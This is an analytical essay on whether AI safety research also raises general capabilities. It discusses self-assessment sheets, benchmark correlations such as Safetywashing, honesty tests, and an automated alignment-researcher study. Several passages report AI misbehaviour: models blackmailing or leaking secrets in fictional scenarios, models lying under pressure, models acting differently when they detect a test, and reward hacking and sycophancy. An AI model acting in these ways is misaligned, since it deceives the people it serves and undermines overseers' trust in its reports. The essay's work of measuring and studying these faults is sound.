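In their answer on red teaming, Zou and colleagues warn that companies or countries may race harder if people worry less about deceptive AI, a danger that no capability benchmark would measure. Two of the paper's co-authors, Hendrycks and Mazeika, had designed the questions it answers.

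Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, test AI systems on decisions that people can't easily mark as right or wrong. They look for pairs of answers that can't both be right. For example, a chess program should give a position the same value after the board is rotated, if rotation doesn't affect the game. Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human, changed its evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. When GPT-3.5 made mock bail decisions, it sometimes favoured bail only after the researchers lengthened the suspect's criminal record.

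Their answer to question 9 is a single sentence: "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." Readers can't check this, because they don't know what the authors took out. In an appendix, the authors also test prompts that tell a model to consider the opposite question, or a plainer wording of the same one, before it answers. These prompts are at most a minor exception, but they show how hard it is to study a fault without also trying to correct it.

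Under red teaming, Fluri and colleagues accept that later work to make systems pass their tests might improve capabilities, and reply that this applies to all research on evaluation. That is true, but it doesn't make the side effect smaller. Their own results suggest how large it could be. When they let the chess program examine eight times as many positions before each judgement, the number of failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Ordinary capability progress therefore brings some of the improvement in consistency, and a developer who wanted to pass the tests could build a stronger system.

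Daniels-Koch and Freedman, who worked on RLHF with several teachers of differing expertise, give the most candid answers. They write that better reward models have already improved language models and that further progress could hasten existential risk. It could also reduce the expertise needed to train AI systems, which would let more people use them for antisocial purposes. Under question 12 they admit that the work may help with research and sequential decision-making.

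They argue that RLHF mostly helps with goals that are hard to specify. Developers can already train a system to increase something easy to count, such as clicks, but progress on safety is much harder to measure. Better human feedback might therefore help automated safety research catch up with automated advertising. This argument depends on developers using RLHF mainly for hard-to-specify goals such as safety, and the success of ChatGPT suggests that they will use it for whatever is profitable. Daniels-Koch and Freedman expect improvements in reward modelling to reduce existential risk on balance, but they are uncertain. They add that nothing specific to their project is likely to outweigh a reader's strong views about RLHF research in general.

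At the other extreme, *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (Hou and Green, 2023) proposes a way of thinking about human values at the level of individuals, organisations, nations and the world. It contains no experiments or new techniques. Hou and Green answer question 9 by saying that their framework encourages people to consider safety before capabilities, and conclude that it "promotes safety more than hindering it". They may well be right, but the same answer would fit nearly any paper on ethics.

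### What self-assessment can show

All four sets of authors concluded or hoped that their work was good for safety. This is unsurprising, because researchers who expected their work to do harm would probably not have published it. None of them answers question 9 with a capability score, although Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure both the safety gain and the effect on general capabilities.

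A favourable self-assessment is therefore weak evidence. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 60% of safety projects improve the balance, and that researchers claim an improvement for 98% of those projects and 90% of the others. A favourable assessment then raises the chance that a project improves the balance from 60% to only 62%, while an unfavourable one lowers it to 23%. Researchers have little reason to invent a fault in their own work, so admissions such as those by Daniels-Koch and Freedman deserve more weight than assurances.

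This creates a problem for any funder who selects projects with the sheet. Daniels-Koch and Freedman would do worse than authors who had thought less carefully or written more vaguely, and applicants would soon notice. The sheet probably works best when no decision depends on it, as a way of making researchers consider a side effect before they publish. It also produces claims that others can test, such as that a method does not broadly improve a model. An inexpensive experiment would be to have two outsiders fill in the sheet for the same paper and compare their answers with the authors'. If the three sets of answers differed widely, they would depend more on who filled in the sheet than on the project.

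### Ratings of whole research areas

Judging whole fields avoids some of this bias, because nobody is judging their own paper. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a 2022 essay by Hendrycks and his co-author, does this for twelve areas of safety research. It gives each area up to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress extra work would bring), but describes the effect on capabilities only in words. The table shows eight of the twelve areas.

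| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Expected side effect on capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to adversarial inputs | 3 | 1 | 2 | Almost none for images, some for text |
| Detecting unusual inputs or behaviour | 3 | 2 | 2 | Especially easy to avoid |
| Calibrated, understandable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 | None by default |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 | None so far |
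| Honesty | 3 | 3 | 2 | Avoidable if kept apart from accuracy |
| Aversion to power | 3 | 3 | 2 | Lowers capabilities |
| AI to improve political decisions | 2 | 3 | 2 | Possibly hard to avoid |
| Cooperation between AI systems | 3 | 3 | 1 | Avoidable with care |

Calibration, the part of reliability research that this list covers most directly, passes the capability test easily because many methods adjust a finished model's stated confidence without changing its answers. It still has only five dots, tied with transparency for the lowest total, because many people already work on it and the essay rates it as less important.

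The judgement about calibration also depends on how researchers measure it. The essay warns against using the Brier score as the main measure. This score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence scores 0.24, while one that is right 80% of the time and always claims 80% scores 0.16. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the improvement comes entirely from accuracy. A researcher who reported only the Brier score could present a gain in general capabilities as a gain in calibration.

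Methods within a single research area can differ in how much they improve general capabilities. The essay reports that automated attacks on text models do little for general capabilities, while training on tricky examples written by people seems to improve them. In honesty research, the essay also raises the concern that lie detectors could reveal knowledge hidden in a model, which developers could then use to make the model more capable. So a funder who approves of a field still has to assess each project.

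Some of these judgements are disputable. The authors think forecasting research might stay separate from general capabilities, partly because forecasting skill and IQ are not strongly related. Yet studies of forecasting tournaments have found that better forecasters tend to score higher on intelligence tests, and the essay lists the objection that prediction is the essence of intelligence. The authors say forecasting research should be discouraged if it begins to contribute to general capabilities.

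They also judged that transparency research was having no impact on capabilities research. That judgment needed a qualification within months, when the developers of the H3 language model drew on interpretability work, so a rating of a field should include a date.

The authors listed only problems on which they thought researchers could avoid capabilities externalities, so they left out training models on people's preferences about everyday tasks, as in RLHF. The ratings therefore can't show whether the rule excludes valuable fields.

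### Funders and expert priorities

At least one public funder has written a similar test into a call for proposals. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation launched its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with money from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The call excluded proposals that would increase safety mainly as a downstream effect of better performance on ordinary measures, such as accuracy on standard tasks.

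This requirement is close to question 14 of the X-risk sheet, except that it determines who can get funding. Reviewers can apply it before any results exist because it concerns how a project would improve safety. But it does not limit side effects. A team would still qualify if it trained a model to break fewer rules and also made the model a better programmer, or if its work on calibration persuaded many more companies to buy the product.

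A funder can write a more exact condition about a particular dangerous skill than about general capabilities. In discussing AI for computer security, Hendrycks and his co-author report the criticism that funders should begin with exploratory grants and strongly discourage work that creates new means of attack. Reviewers can tell much more easily whether a project produces attack software than whether it will make AI more capable in general.

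Expert rankings of research can leave out its effects on general capabilities. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published a survey in which 53 specialists rated 105 areas of AI reliability and security research. They judged how much solving an area's problems would reduce severe harm, and how much progress an extra $10 million over two years would bring. Neither rating measured how the work would affect general capabilities. The highest-ranked area was about forecasting what AI systems will be able to do, and six of the top ten were about better tests for dangerous capabilities.

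A funder who followed this ranking would mostly pay for measurement, which usually contributes less to capabilities than new training methods do. Tests that developers can train against are an exception, as Fluri and colleagues acknowledge about their own. The ranking is also less useful for comparing the reliability projects that the critics worry about, because two areas could get the same rating for harm prevented and progress per dollar even if only one of them would bring in a new group of customers.

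### Keeping findings private

A laboratory can reduce technique spillover to its competitors by not publishing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default. In its charter of the same year, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, and sharing safety research to become more important. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up progress in the field.

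Companies also withhold research for commercial reasons. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI, to protect its competitive position. Outsiders therefore can't assume that a company has stopped publishing because it is concerned about externalities. The company can also still use unpublished findings in its own models.

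These policies require someone to sort results into safety and capabilities before publication, but methods such as RLHF and Anthropic's constitutional training belong to both. A policy of publishing safety work and withholding capabilities work allows these methods to be published. One participant in an online discussion said that the leading laboratories rarely share research that improves their best models, although many still publish safety work with commercial uses. If that is right, these companies' published safety research leans towards work with the largest effect on deployment.

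It seems better to leave the capability ideas out of an otherwise open paper, as Fluri and colleagues did, than to withhold the whole paper. Other researchers still get the test and the evidence of the fault. But they lose any idea for correcting it that would also have helped safety, and only the authors know how useful those ideas were.

### Counting papers and computing power

People also try to judge whole laboratories by the share of their effort that goes to safety. A count posted online in 2026 covered 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, all from before 2026. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, and a statistical model then estimated how the share changed over time. The share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, which has the strongest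 reputation for safety of the three.

Critics soon found problems with the count. It had missed a separate Anthropic website where many of the company's alignment posts appear. DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its chatbots, which makes its safety share look smaller. Most importantly, companies don't publish most of their work on the capabilities of their best models. If a laboratory completes 20 safety projects and 180 capabilities projects, and publishes all of the safety projects but only 20 of the capabilities projects, safety makes up 50% of its papers but 10% of its research. The author had described the result as an accurate measurement with a doubtful connection to the quantity of interest, which is fair.

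A paper's title is also a poor guide to its purpose. A reader who saw only the title *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* would probably expect a paper about building a better product, but Ouyang and colleagues presented it as alignment research.

Computing power might be a better measure, because it is harder to hide from the company's own accountants than unpublished work is from outsiders. Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, though Gan cautions that the figure rests on best-effort labels for one week. The laboratory in Gan's model starts out giving safety about 9% of its research compute. Gan also cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use.

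Such percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of different totals. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. If its compute then doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for a leading laboratory, the pledged amount would be 5% of the total after one year and 1.25% after two. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received compute on the promised scale, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month.

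### When one project serves both purposes

Even a company that recorded every computing job honestly would have to decide how to label jobs with two purposes. Suppose 60% of its research compute goes to work that only advances capabilities, 4% to work that only advances safety, and 36% to work that does both, such as training a model to follow instructions more dependably. Safety's share could be anywhere from 4% to 40%, depending on how the company labels the work that does both.

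Splitting the 36 units in half gives 22%, but the half is arbitrary because the same computation produces both results. Farmers have the same trouble dividing the cost of a sheep between its wool and its meat. Labelling jobs by team doesn't help much, because a safety team may train a model that the product team later sells, and a product team may remove a fault that could have hurt somebody.

Outsiders would find it even harder to check the labels. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a job trains a model or serves customers, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and its own use, so the chips themselves would not show what a job was for.

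How laboratories label dual-purpose research matters most if governments or voluntary agreements set a minimum share of compute for safety. A laboratory that reported 6% and had to reach 15% could relabel dual-purpose work that uses another 9% as safety research, without reallocating any compute. Requiring laboratories to publish their safety research in detail would make this harder, because other researchers could object to the labels. But it would also pass any capability gains to competitors.

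Another approach is to count only the compute that a laboratory would not have used without its concern for safety. In the example this is probably close to 4%, since customers would have paid for most of the other work. The measure suits a regulator who wants to know what a company is giving up for safety. But it gives almost no credit to reliability research that prevents harm and also sells, and someone has to guess what the company would have done anyway.

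## Measuring the balance with benchmarks and controlled tests

Whether a laboratory counts work as safety research depends partly on who labels it. Researchers can use test scores to check these labels without relying on anyone's intentions. They either compare many existing models to see whether those that do well on a safety test are simply the more capable ones, or change a single model and measure its safety and general capabilities before and after.

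### Comparing many models

Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues made the best-known comparison in *Safetywashing*. They tested 27 base models, trained only to predict text, and 26 chat models, trained further to hold conversations. They collected each model's scores on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

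They first rescaled each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models. They then used principal component analysis to combine the 12 scores into the weighted sum that varied most across models, and used this sum as each model's capability score. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation in benchmark scores among chat models and 78.3% among base models.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. They reversed some scores so that a higher number always meant a safer model.

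Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with capabilities is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models. Its correlations for the two calibration measures are with MMLU accuracy rather than the capability score.

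| Safety benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on MMLU | Stated probabilities are close to the outcomes | 95.5% |
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Its conversation pleases an AI judge | 78.7% |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Its confidence matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
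| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts that try to get round its restrictions | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity knowledge | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" (Ren et al., 2024) reports that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it covers were closely correlated with general capabilities. For example, a developer can raise a model's TruthfulQA score just by training a bigger model, then present the result as progress on safety. But sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so ordinary progress wouldn't have fixed it.

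The results for ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI suggest that scores on tests of what a model knows about right and wrong correlate with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves may not. Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues offered this distinction but warned against relying on it without measuring. *Safetywashing* mainly argues that clever reasoning has a poor record of identifying which safety problems are separate from capability.

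### One metric, two uses

The two calibration measures give very different results because the Brier score combines two things. For a model that states the same confidence c on every question and is right with probability p, the score is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p),

where the first term is the calibration error, squared, and the second is smallest when the model is nearly always right.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time but always reports 95% confidence. Its Brier score is 0.0225 + 0.16, or 0.1825. If researchers lower the reported confidence to 80% without changing any answers, the score falls to 0.16, and all of that improvement comes from calibration. A different model that is right 90% of the time but always reports 70% confidence scores 0.04 + 0.09, or 0.13. This beats the perfectly calibrated model even though the second model's confidence is 20 points off. The Brier score can therefore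 isolate calibration when the model stays the same, yet still mostly track accuracy in comparisons between models.

*Safetywashing* rejects limiting such metrics to comparisons on a single model as a remedy, because researchers and companies ignore such limits once a metric becomes popular. Early work on image classifiers' robustness to corrupted pictures used scores that controlled for ordinary accuracy, but later work moved away from them. Google DeepMind reported results on one half of BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety measure, although the test's developers had included that half only for comparison. Scores on that half had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

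These cases are good evidence about published claims, where nobody enforces the rule. They matter less to a funder, who can require grantees to run a same-model comparison.

### From a correlation to the default trend

To apply the rule that safety should improve more than it would have through ordinary progress, a funder needs the slope of the default trend, which a rank correlation doesn't measure. If a safety score rises from 60.1 to 60.2 to 60.3 across three increasingly capable models, the rank correlation is 100% even though ordinary progress adds almost nothing to the score. The correlation can also be low when the scores of a few models rise steeply.

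A high correlation with capability doesn't rule out progress beyond the trend. TruthfulQA's correlation is 81.2%, which squares to about 66%, so capability accounts for roughly two thirds of the variation in its rankings and leaves a third unexplained.

The weak correlations are also imprecise. For Discrim-Eval, which tests whether a model discriminates by age, sex or race in its decisions, the correlation was 33.2%. With 26 models, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −6% to 64%, which extends well past the 40% mark. The corresponding interval for TruthfulQA is about 62% to 91%. Both intervals should be wider, because several of the models come from the same families.

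Causation is harder to establish. The default trend is supposed to show what happens without dedicated safety work, but developers give nearly every chat model some safety training. If the companies with the largest models also do the most safety training, safety and capability will rise together even if capability contributes nothing. Base models, which haven't had this training, provide a partial check. Among them, TruthfulQA still had a 69.7% correlation with capability and sycophancy had −65.6%, so safety training can't fully explain either result.

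### Do the results hold for newer models?

The models in *Safetywashing* are more than two years old. The broadest successor is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026), which tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. It excluded eight benchmarks because their scores hardly differed between models or depended too much on answer format.

They grouped the benchmarks by the concept they claimed to measure and checked whether those in the same group ranked the models similarly. The reasoning and knowledge benchmarks did, but they agreed about as well across the two groups as within them. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests or avoiding bias often disagreed with others in their own group, and some correlations were negative. Rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another.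 The findings held separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released afterwards.

This supports the main result of *Safetywashing* for newer models, though it isn't an exact replication, because Desai and colleagues didn't compute a single capability score. They also found that benchmarks in which an AI model grades free-form answers resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did. Some of the apparent link between safety and capability may therefore come from the test format. For instance, *Safetywashing* used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and MMLU is also multiple choice.

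The bias benchmark BBQ shows how a test can measure the wrong thing. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. They also found that BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report with a new model.

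How closely agent-safety scores track general capability depends heavily on the choice of metric and models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads the record of an agent's actions and judges whether they were unsafe. A score that counted both missed unsafe records and false alarms had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. A score that counted only how often the model recognised harmless records had a correlation of 0.16, down from 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models.

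They also saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18. When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A correlation from a handful of models is therefore weak evidence.

Another weakness of AgentHarm is that it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the second-worst score on a test of graduate-level science. It may refuse harmful requests more often than the others, or it may be bad at carrying them out. If incompetence explains some of its score, a more capable version would look less safe even if it refused just as many harmful requests.

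In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail people or leak secrets, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 over 21 models. Over 40 models the correlation was −0.16, but the uncertainty was too large to show that the relationship had weakened. *PropensityBench* (2025), which also tests agents, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and had one of the worst safety results.

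*Safetywashing* tested ratings from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, as a measure of alignment and found a 62.1% correlation with capability. In 2024 some people counted these votes as a measure of safety, and a year later *PropensityBench* counted them as a measure of capability. The second use seems better, but the change shows how much a result can depend on whether a benchmark is classed as safety or capability.

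More data won't remove all of these problems. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues used 192 models and eight safety benchmarks, and still describe benchmarks as redundant and heavily correlated. They also say models may deliberately perform differently when they detect a test. *Safety Washing*, a separate paper with nearly the same name as the 2024 study, uses the term "safety washing" for a gap between a model's benchmark results and its behaviour in real use. This gap could exist even for a benchmark that doesn't correlate with capability.

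### Separating honesty from accuracy

If a benchmark mixes safety with capability, researchers can try to design one that separates them. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this for honesty, which many tests mix with accuracy.

MASK compares a model's statements with its own beliefs. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the test, which has over 1,500 examples in six categories, first elicits what the model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Some prompts ask the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and others push it to invent statistics.

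Suppose a bridge opened in 1985. A model that believes it opened in 1990, and says so even when a prompt pushes it to say 1975, is honest but inaccurate. A model that believes the correct date but says 1975 under the same pressure has accurate beliefs but is dishonest. An ordinary quiz would mark both answers wrong.

Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate on MASK but no more honest, and that leading models often lied under pressure despite high scores on truthfulness benchmarks. They also found that simple interventions, including changes to a model's internal activity, could make it more honest. This is good evidence that honesty can improve separately from accuracy, and that ordinary progress in capabilities wasn't improving it. It doesn't show that every method improves honesty alone, so a method tested on MASK still needs its own check for side effects.

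### Changing one model

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrated the second design with anomaly detection, which means recognising inputs unlike those a model learned from. They plotted the accuracy of ordinary image classifiers against their ability to detect anomalies. The two rose together, forming a default trend. A method that improved accuracy moved a model along this trend. Another method improved detection without a substantial gain in accuracy, which lifted the model above the trend. The trend across many models shows what ordinary progress would bring, so a modified model's position above it shows what the method adds.

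Anomaly detection correlated with accuracy, but a plot of the two could still distinguish a real safety gain from a by-product of higher accuracy. This weakens the advice in *Safetywashing* to avoid safety benchmarks that correlate highly with capability. The advice makes more sense for headline scores, which companies publish without a trend line.

Adversarial training is an older example of a safety method that reduces capability, since it lowers an image classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures. In *Safetywashing*, resistance to altered pictures had a −41.8% correlation with ordinary accuracy across 63 adversarially trained classifiers. But accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of naturally confusing photographs, had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy. People call both abilities "robustness", but a project to improve resistance to altered pictures would probably pass a test for capabilities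 externalities, while a project to improve accuracy on ImageNet-A would probably fail.

### What safety training does to reasoning

Recent controlled tests on language models mostly concern reasoning. *Safety Tax* (2025) studied the common practice of training a model to reason and then training it to be safe. The reasoning training made the model less safe, and the safety training restored its safety but made it worse at reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in an experiment with two safety datasets, the one that improved safety more also did more damage to the model's general capabilities.

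The survey overstates its case by defining this loss as something safety training "will inevitably" cause. OpenAI recovered most of what InstructGPT had lost by mixing ordinary text prediction back into its training, and rewarding correct steps made a model better at mathematics. The survey's own evidence supports the weaker claim that remedies so far reduce the loss but leave a small part of it.

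*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) summarises several of these remedies. One team got a better compromise by using safety examples with shorter reasoning, and another froze the parts of the network most important for reasoning while training the rest. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for verifiable results.

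Researchers who measure the safety tax check whether safety training reduces a model's capabilities, whereas critics of reliability research worry that it increases them. *SAVeR$^2$* defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, and counts no tax if the score stays the same or rises. By this measure, a method that made a model safer and also much better at reasoning would be a complete success, but for Hendrycks and Mazeika it would have a large capabilities externality. Both sides could use the same experiment if researchers reported how much capability rose or fell.

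Safety needs to be measured as carefully as capability. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure safety by whether a model refuses harmful questions, though some now also count whether the answer is helpful. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal score. Desai and colleagues found that models with high refusal scores tended to do badly on tests that include harmless requests, so a researcher who reports only refusals may be reporting a change's benefits without its drawbacks.

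### Training models to say they don't know

Training a model to abstain when it is unsure is clearly reliability research, but whether it raises or lowers measured capability depends on the scoring. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and 300 wrong. After training, it gets 670 right and 80 wrong, and declines to answer 250. If right answers score 1 point and wrong answers and abstentions score 0, its total falls from 700 to 670. If wrong answers score −1 instead, its total rises from 400 to 590.

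The training has a safety tax on the first count and a large capabilities externality on the second. The break-even penalty is about 0.14 points for each wrong answer, because the assistant gives 30 fewer right answers and 220 fewer wrong ones. Most customers would probably consider a wrong answer worse than that, so they would prefer the assistant with the lower benchmark score.

Real models show the same pattern. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the other 52%. The newer model was slightly less accurate but made about a third as many errors. This was not a controlled test, because the two models differ in many other ways.

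*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) includes a more controlled test. AI agents searched for training methods that would stop a small open model from concealing its uncertainty. The measures included how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy and whether it recognised questions that have no answer. The model trained with the agents' leading method also outperformed the untrained model on science questions the agents had not used in their search.

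### Automated alignment researchers

The study covered ten faults, including concealing uncertainty, sycophancy, deception and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes, and tried again after seeing the result. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

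Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed. For example, moving from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. They then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even one of them. The leading methods beat the untrained model on an unseen benchmark for all ten faults. They also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults those researchers worked on. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after a first attempt, and the agents' result was the best of about 150.

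The check for capability side effects tested each model on 300 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K problems and 200 prompts from IFEval, which measures whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. A method was rejected if its 95% confidence interval on any of the three lay entirely below the interval for the untrained model.

This check detects only capability losses, so a method that raised MMLU by 10 points would pass. MMLU scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten reported methods, and GSM8K scores did for seven, so the study doesn't show that the safety gains came without capability gains.

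The check also misses fairly large losses. Chen and colleagues calculate that a score would have to drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 points to trigger a rejection. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check can rule out a collapse but can't show that capability is unchanged.

None of these drops was significant on its own, but together they are unlikely to be due to chance. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 tries. This calculation overstates the evidence a little because the ten experiments started from only five different models.

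Chen and colleagues used the same 200 prompts before and after training, so they could have run a better test on the same data by comparing the answers prompt by prompt. Suppose a model follows the instructions on 150 prompts before training and 130 afterwards. The two confidence intervals, about 69% to 81% and 58% to 72%, overlap, so the method passes. But if the model failed 30 prompts that it used to pass and passed 10 that it used to fail, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

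Reliability research aims partly to make models follow instructions, so the agents made the models more reliable in one way and probably less reliable in another. If following instructions counts as a general capability, as it does for Hendrycks and his co-author, these methods lowered capability while improving safety. They therefore carry less risk of a capabilities externality than critics might fear, but developers may not want to use them.

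Such a study could have its largest effect on capability outside the models it trains. Chen and colleagues published their code, and agents that can search for ways to raise safety scores can presumably do the same for mathematics scores. Tests of the trained models would not detect this effect. The counterfactual impact may be small, since other researchers were already testing whether agents could automate this kind of training.

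Automated safety research could also produce false assurance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that its results might look compelling but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues chose faults with existing benchmarks partly to avoid this problem, so their success is little evidence about harder faults that nobody knows how to score.

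### Side effects that test scores miss

A controlled test can establish that a method changed a model, which a comparison of many models can't. But it usually doesn't show how other people will use the method. In 2022, InstructGPT scored slightly lower than GPT-3 on several standard tests, so it would have passed a benchmark test for capabilities externalities. A few months later, nearly the same method produced ChatGPT.

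Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice is more demanding than most of the tests that followed it. They want researchers to measure whether a method can be used to increase general capabilities, which is different from whether it did so in the experiment. Measuring this properly would require someone to try using the method that way.

Scores also don't show how important a safety gain is. On R-Judge's main metric, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues compared. Even a sound metric can give the same credit for fewer leaked passwords as for fewer clumsy jokes, although the two are not equally valuable. Neither design measures the deployment effect, because nobody in these experiments decides whether to buy the product or stop checking its work.

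### A fuller test

A research team could publish a separate result for each of these effects. Suppose the team has trained an assistant to admit when it doesn't know something. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did general capabilities change? | The same 2,000 questions before and after, with changes reported in both directions | −0.5 points (95% interval −1.9 to +0.9) |
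| Did safety beat the default trend? | Comparison with the slope across many untreated models | 6 points above the trend |
| Can others reuse the method for capability? | A second team tries to raise capability scores with it and then, on the same budget, with the best known alternative | No better than the alternative |
| Does it change how people use the product? | Customers receive the old or new version at random | 30% more tasks, half as many uncaught errors per task |
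| Were the prevented failures serious? | Outsiders rate types of failure before they see any results | Mostly minor, with rare severe failures as frequent per task as before |

The first test needs about 2,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point change, if training alters whether the assistant is right on about a tenth of them. That is ten times as many as Chen and colleagues used for IFEval, but running them on a small model still takes little compute. For the second test, Desai and colleagues have published the scores of 53 models on their 56 benchmarks, so other researchers can estimate slopes without rerunning all those models. They would still have to account for the safety training those models had already received.

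The third test used to require a team willing to spend weeks on someone else's method. Automated researchers could now do much of it. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues report for each agent, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the computing power to train the models. The test might reveal a way to raise capability, so the team should decide beforehand who will see the results.

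Only a company with customers can run the fourth test, and the fifth relies on judgement however carefully the team does it. An academic group could still publish the first three results and say that it doesn't know the other two.

In the hypothetical case, total uncaught errors fall by 35%, but wider use raises the number of rare severe failures by 30%. A capability score would not have revealed a problem, and a simple error count would have made the project look like a clear success.
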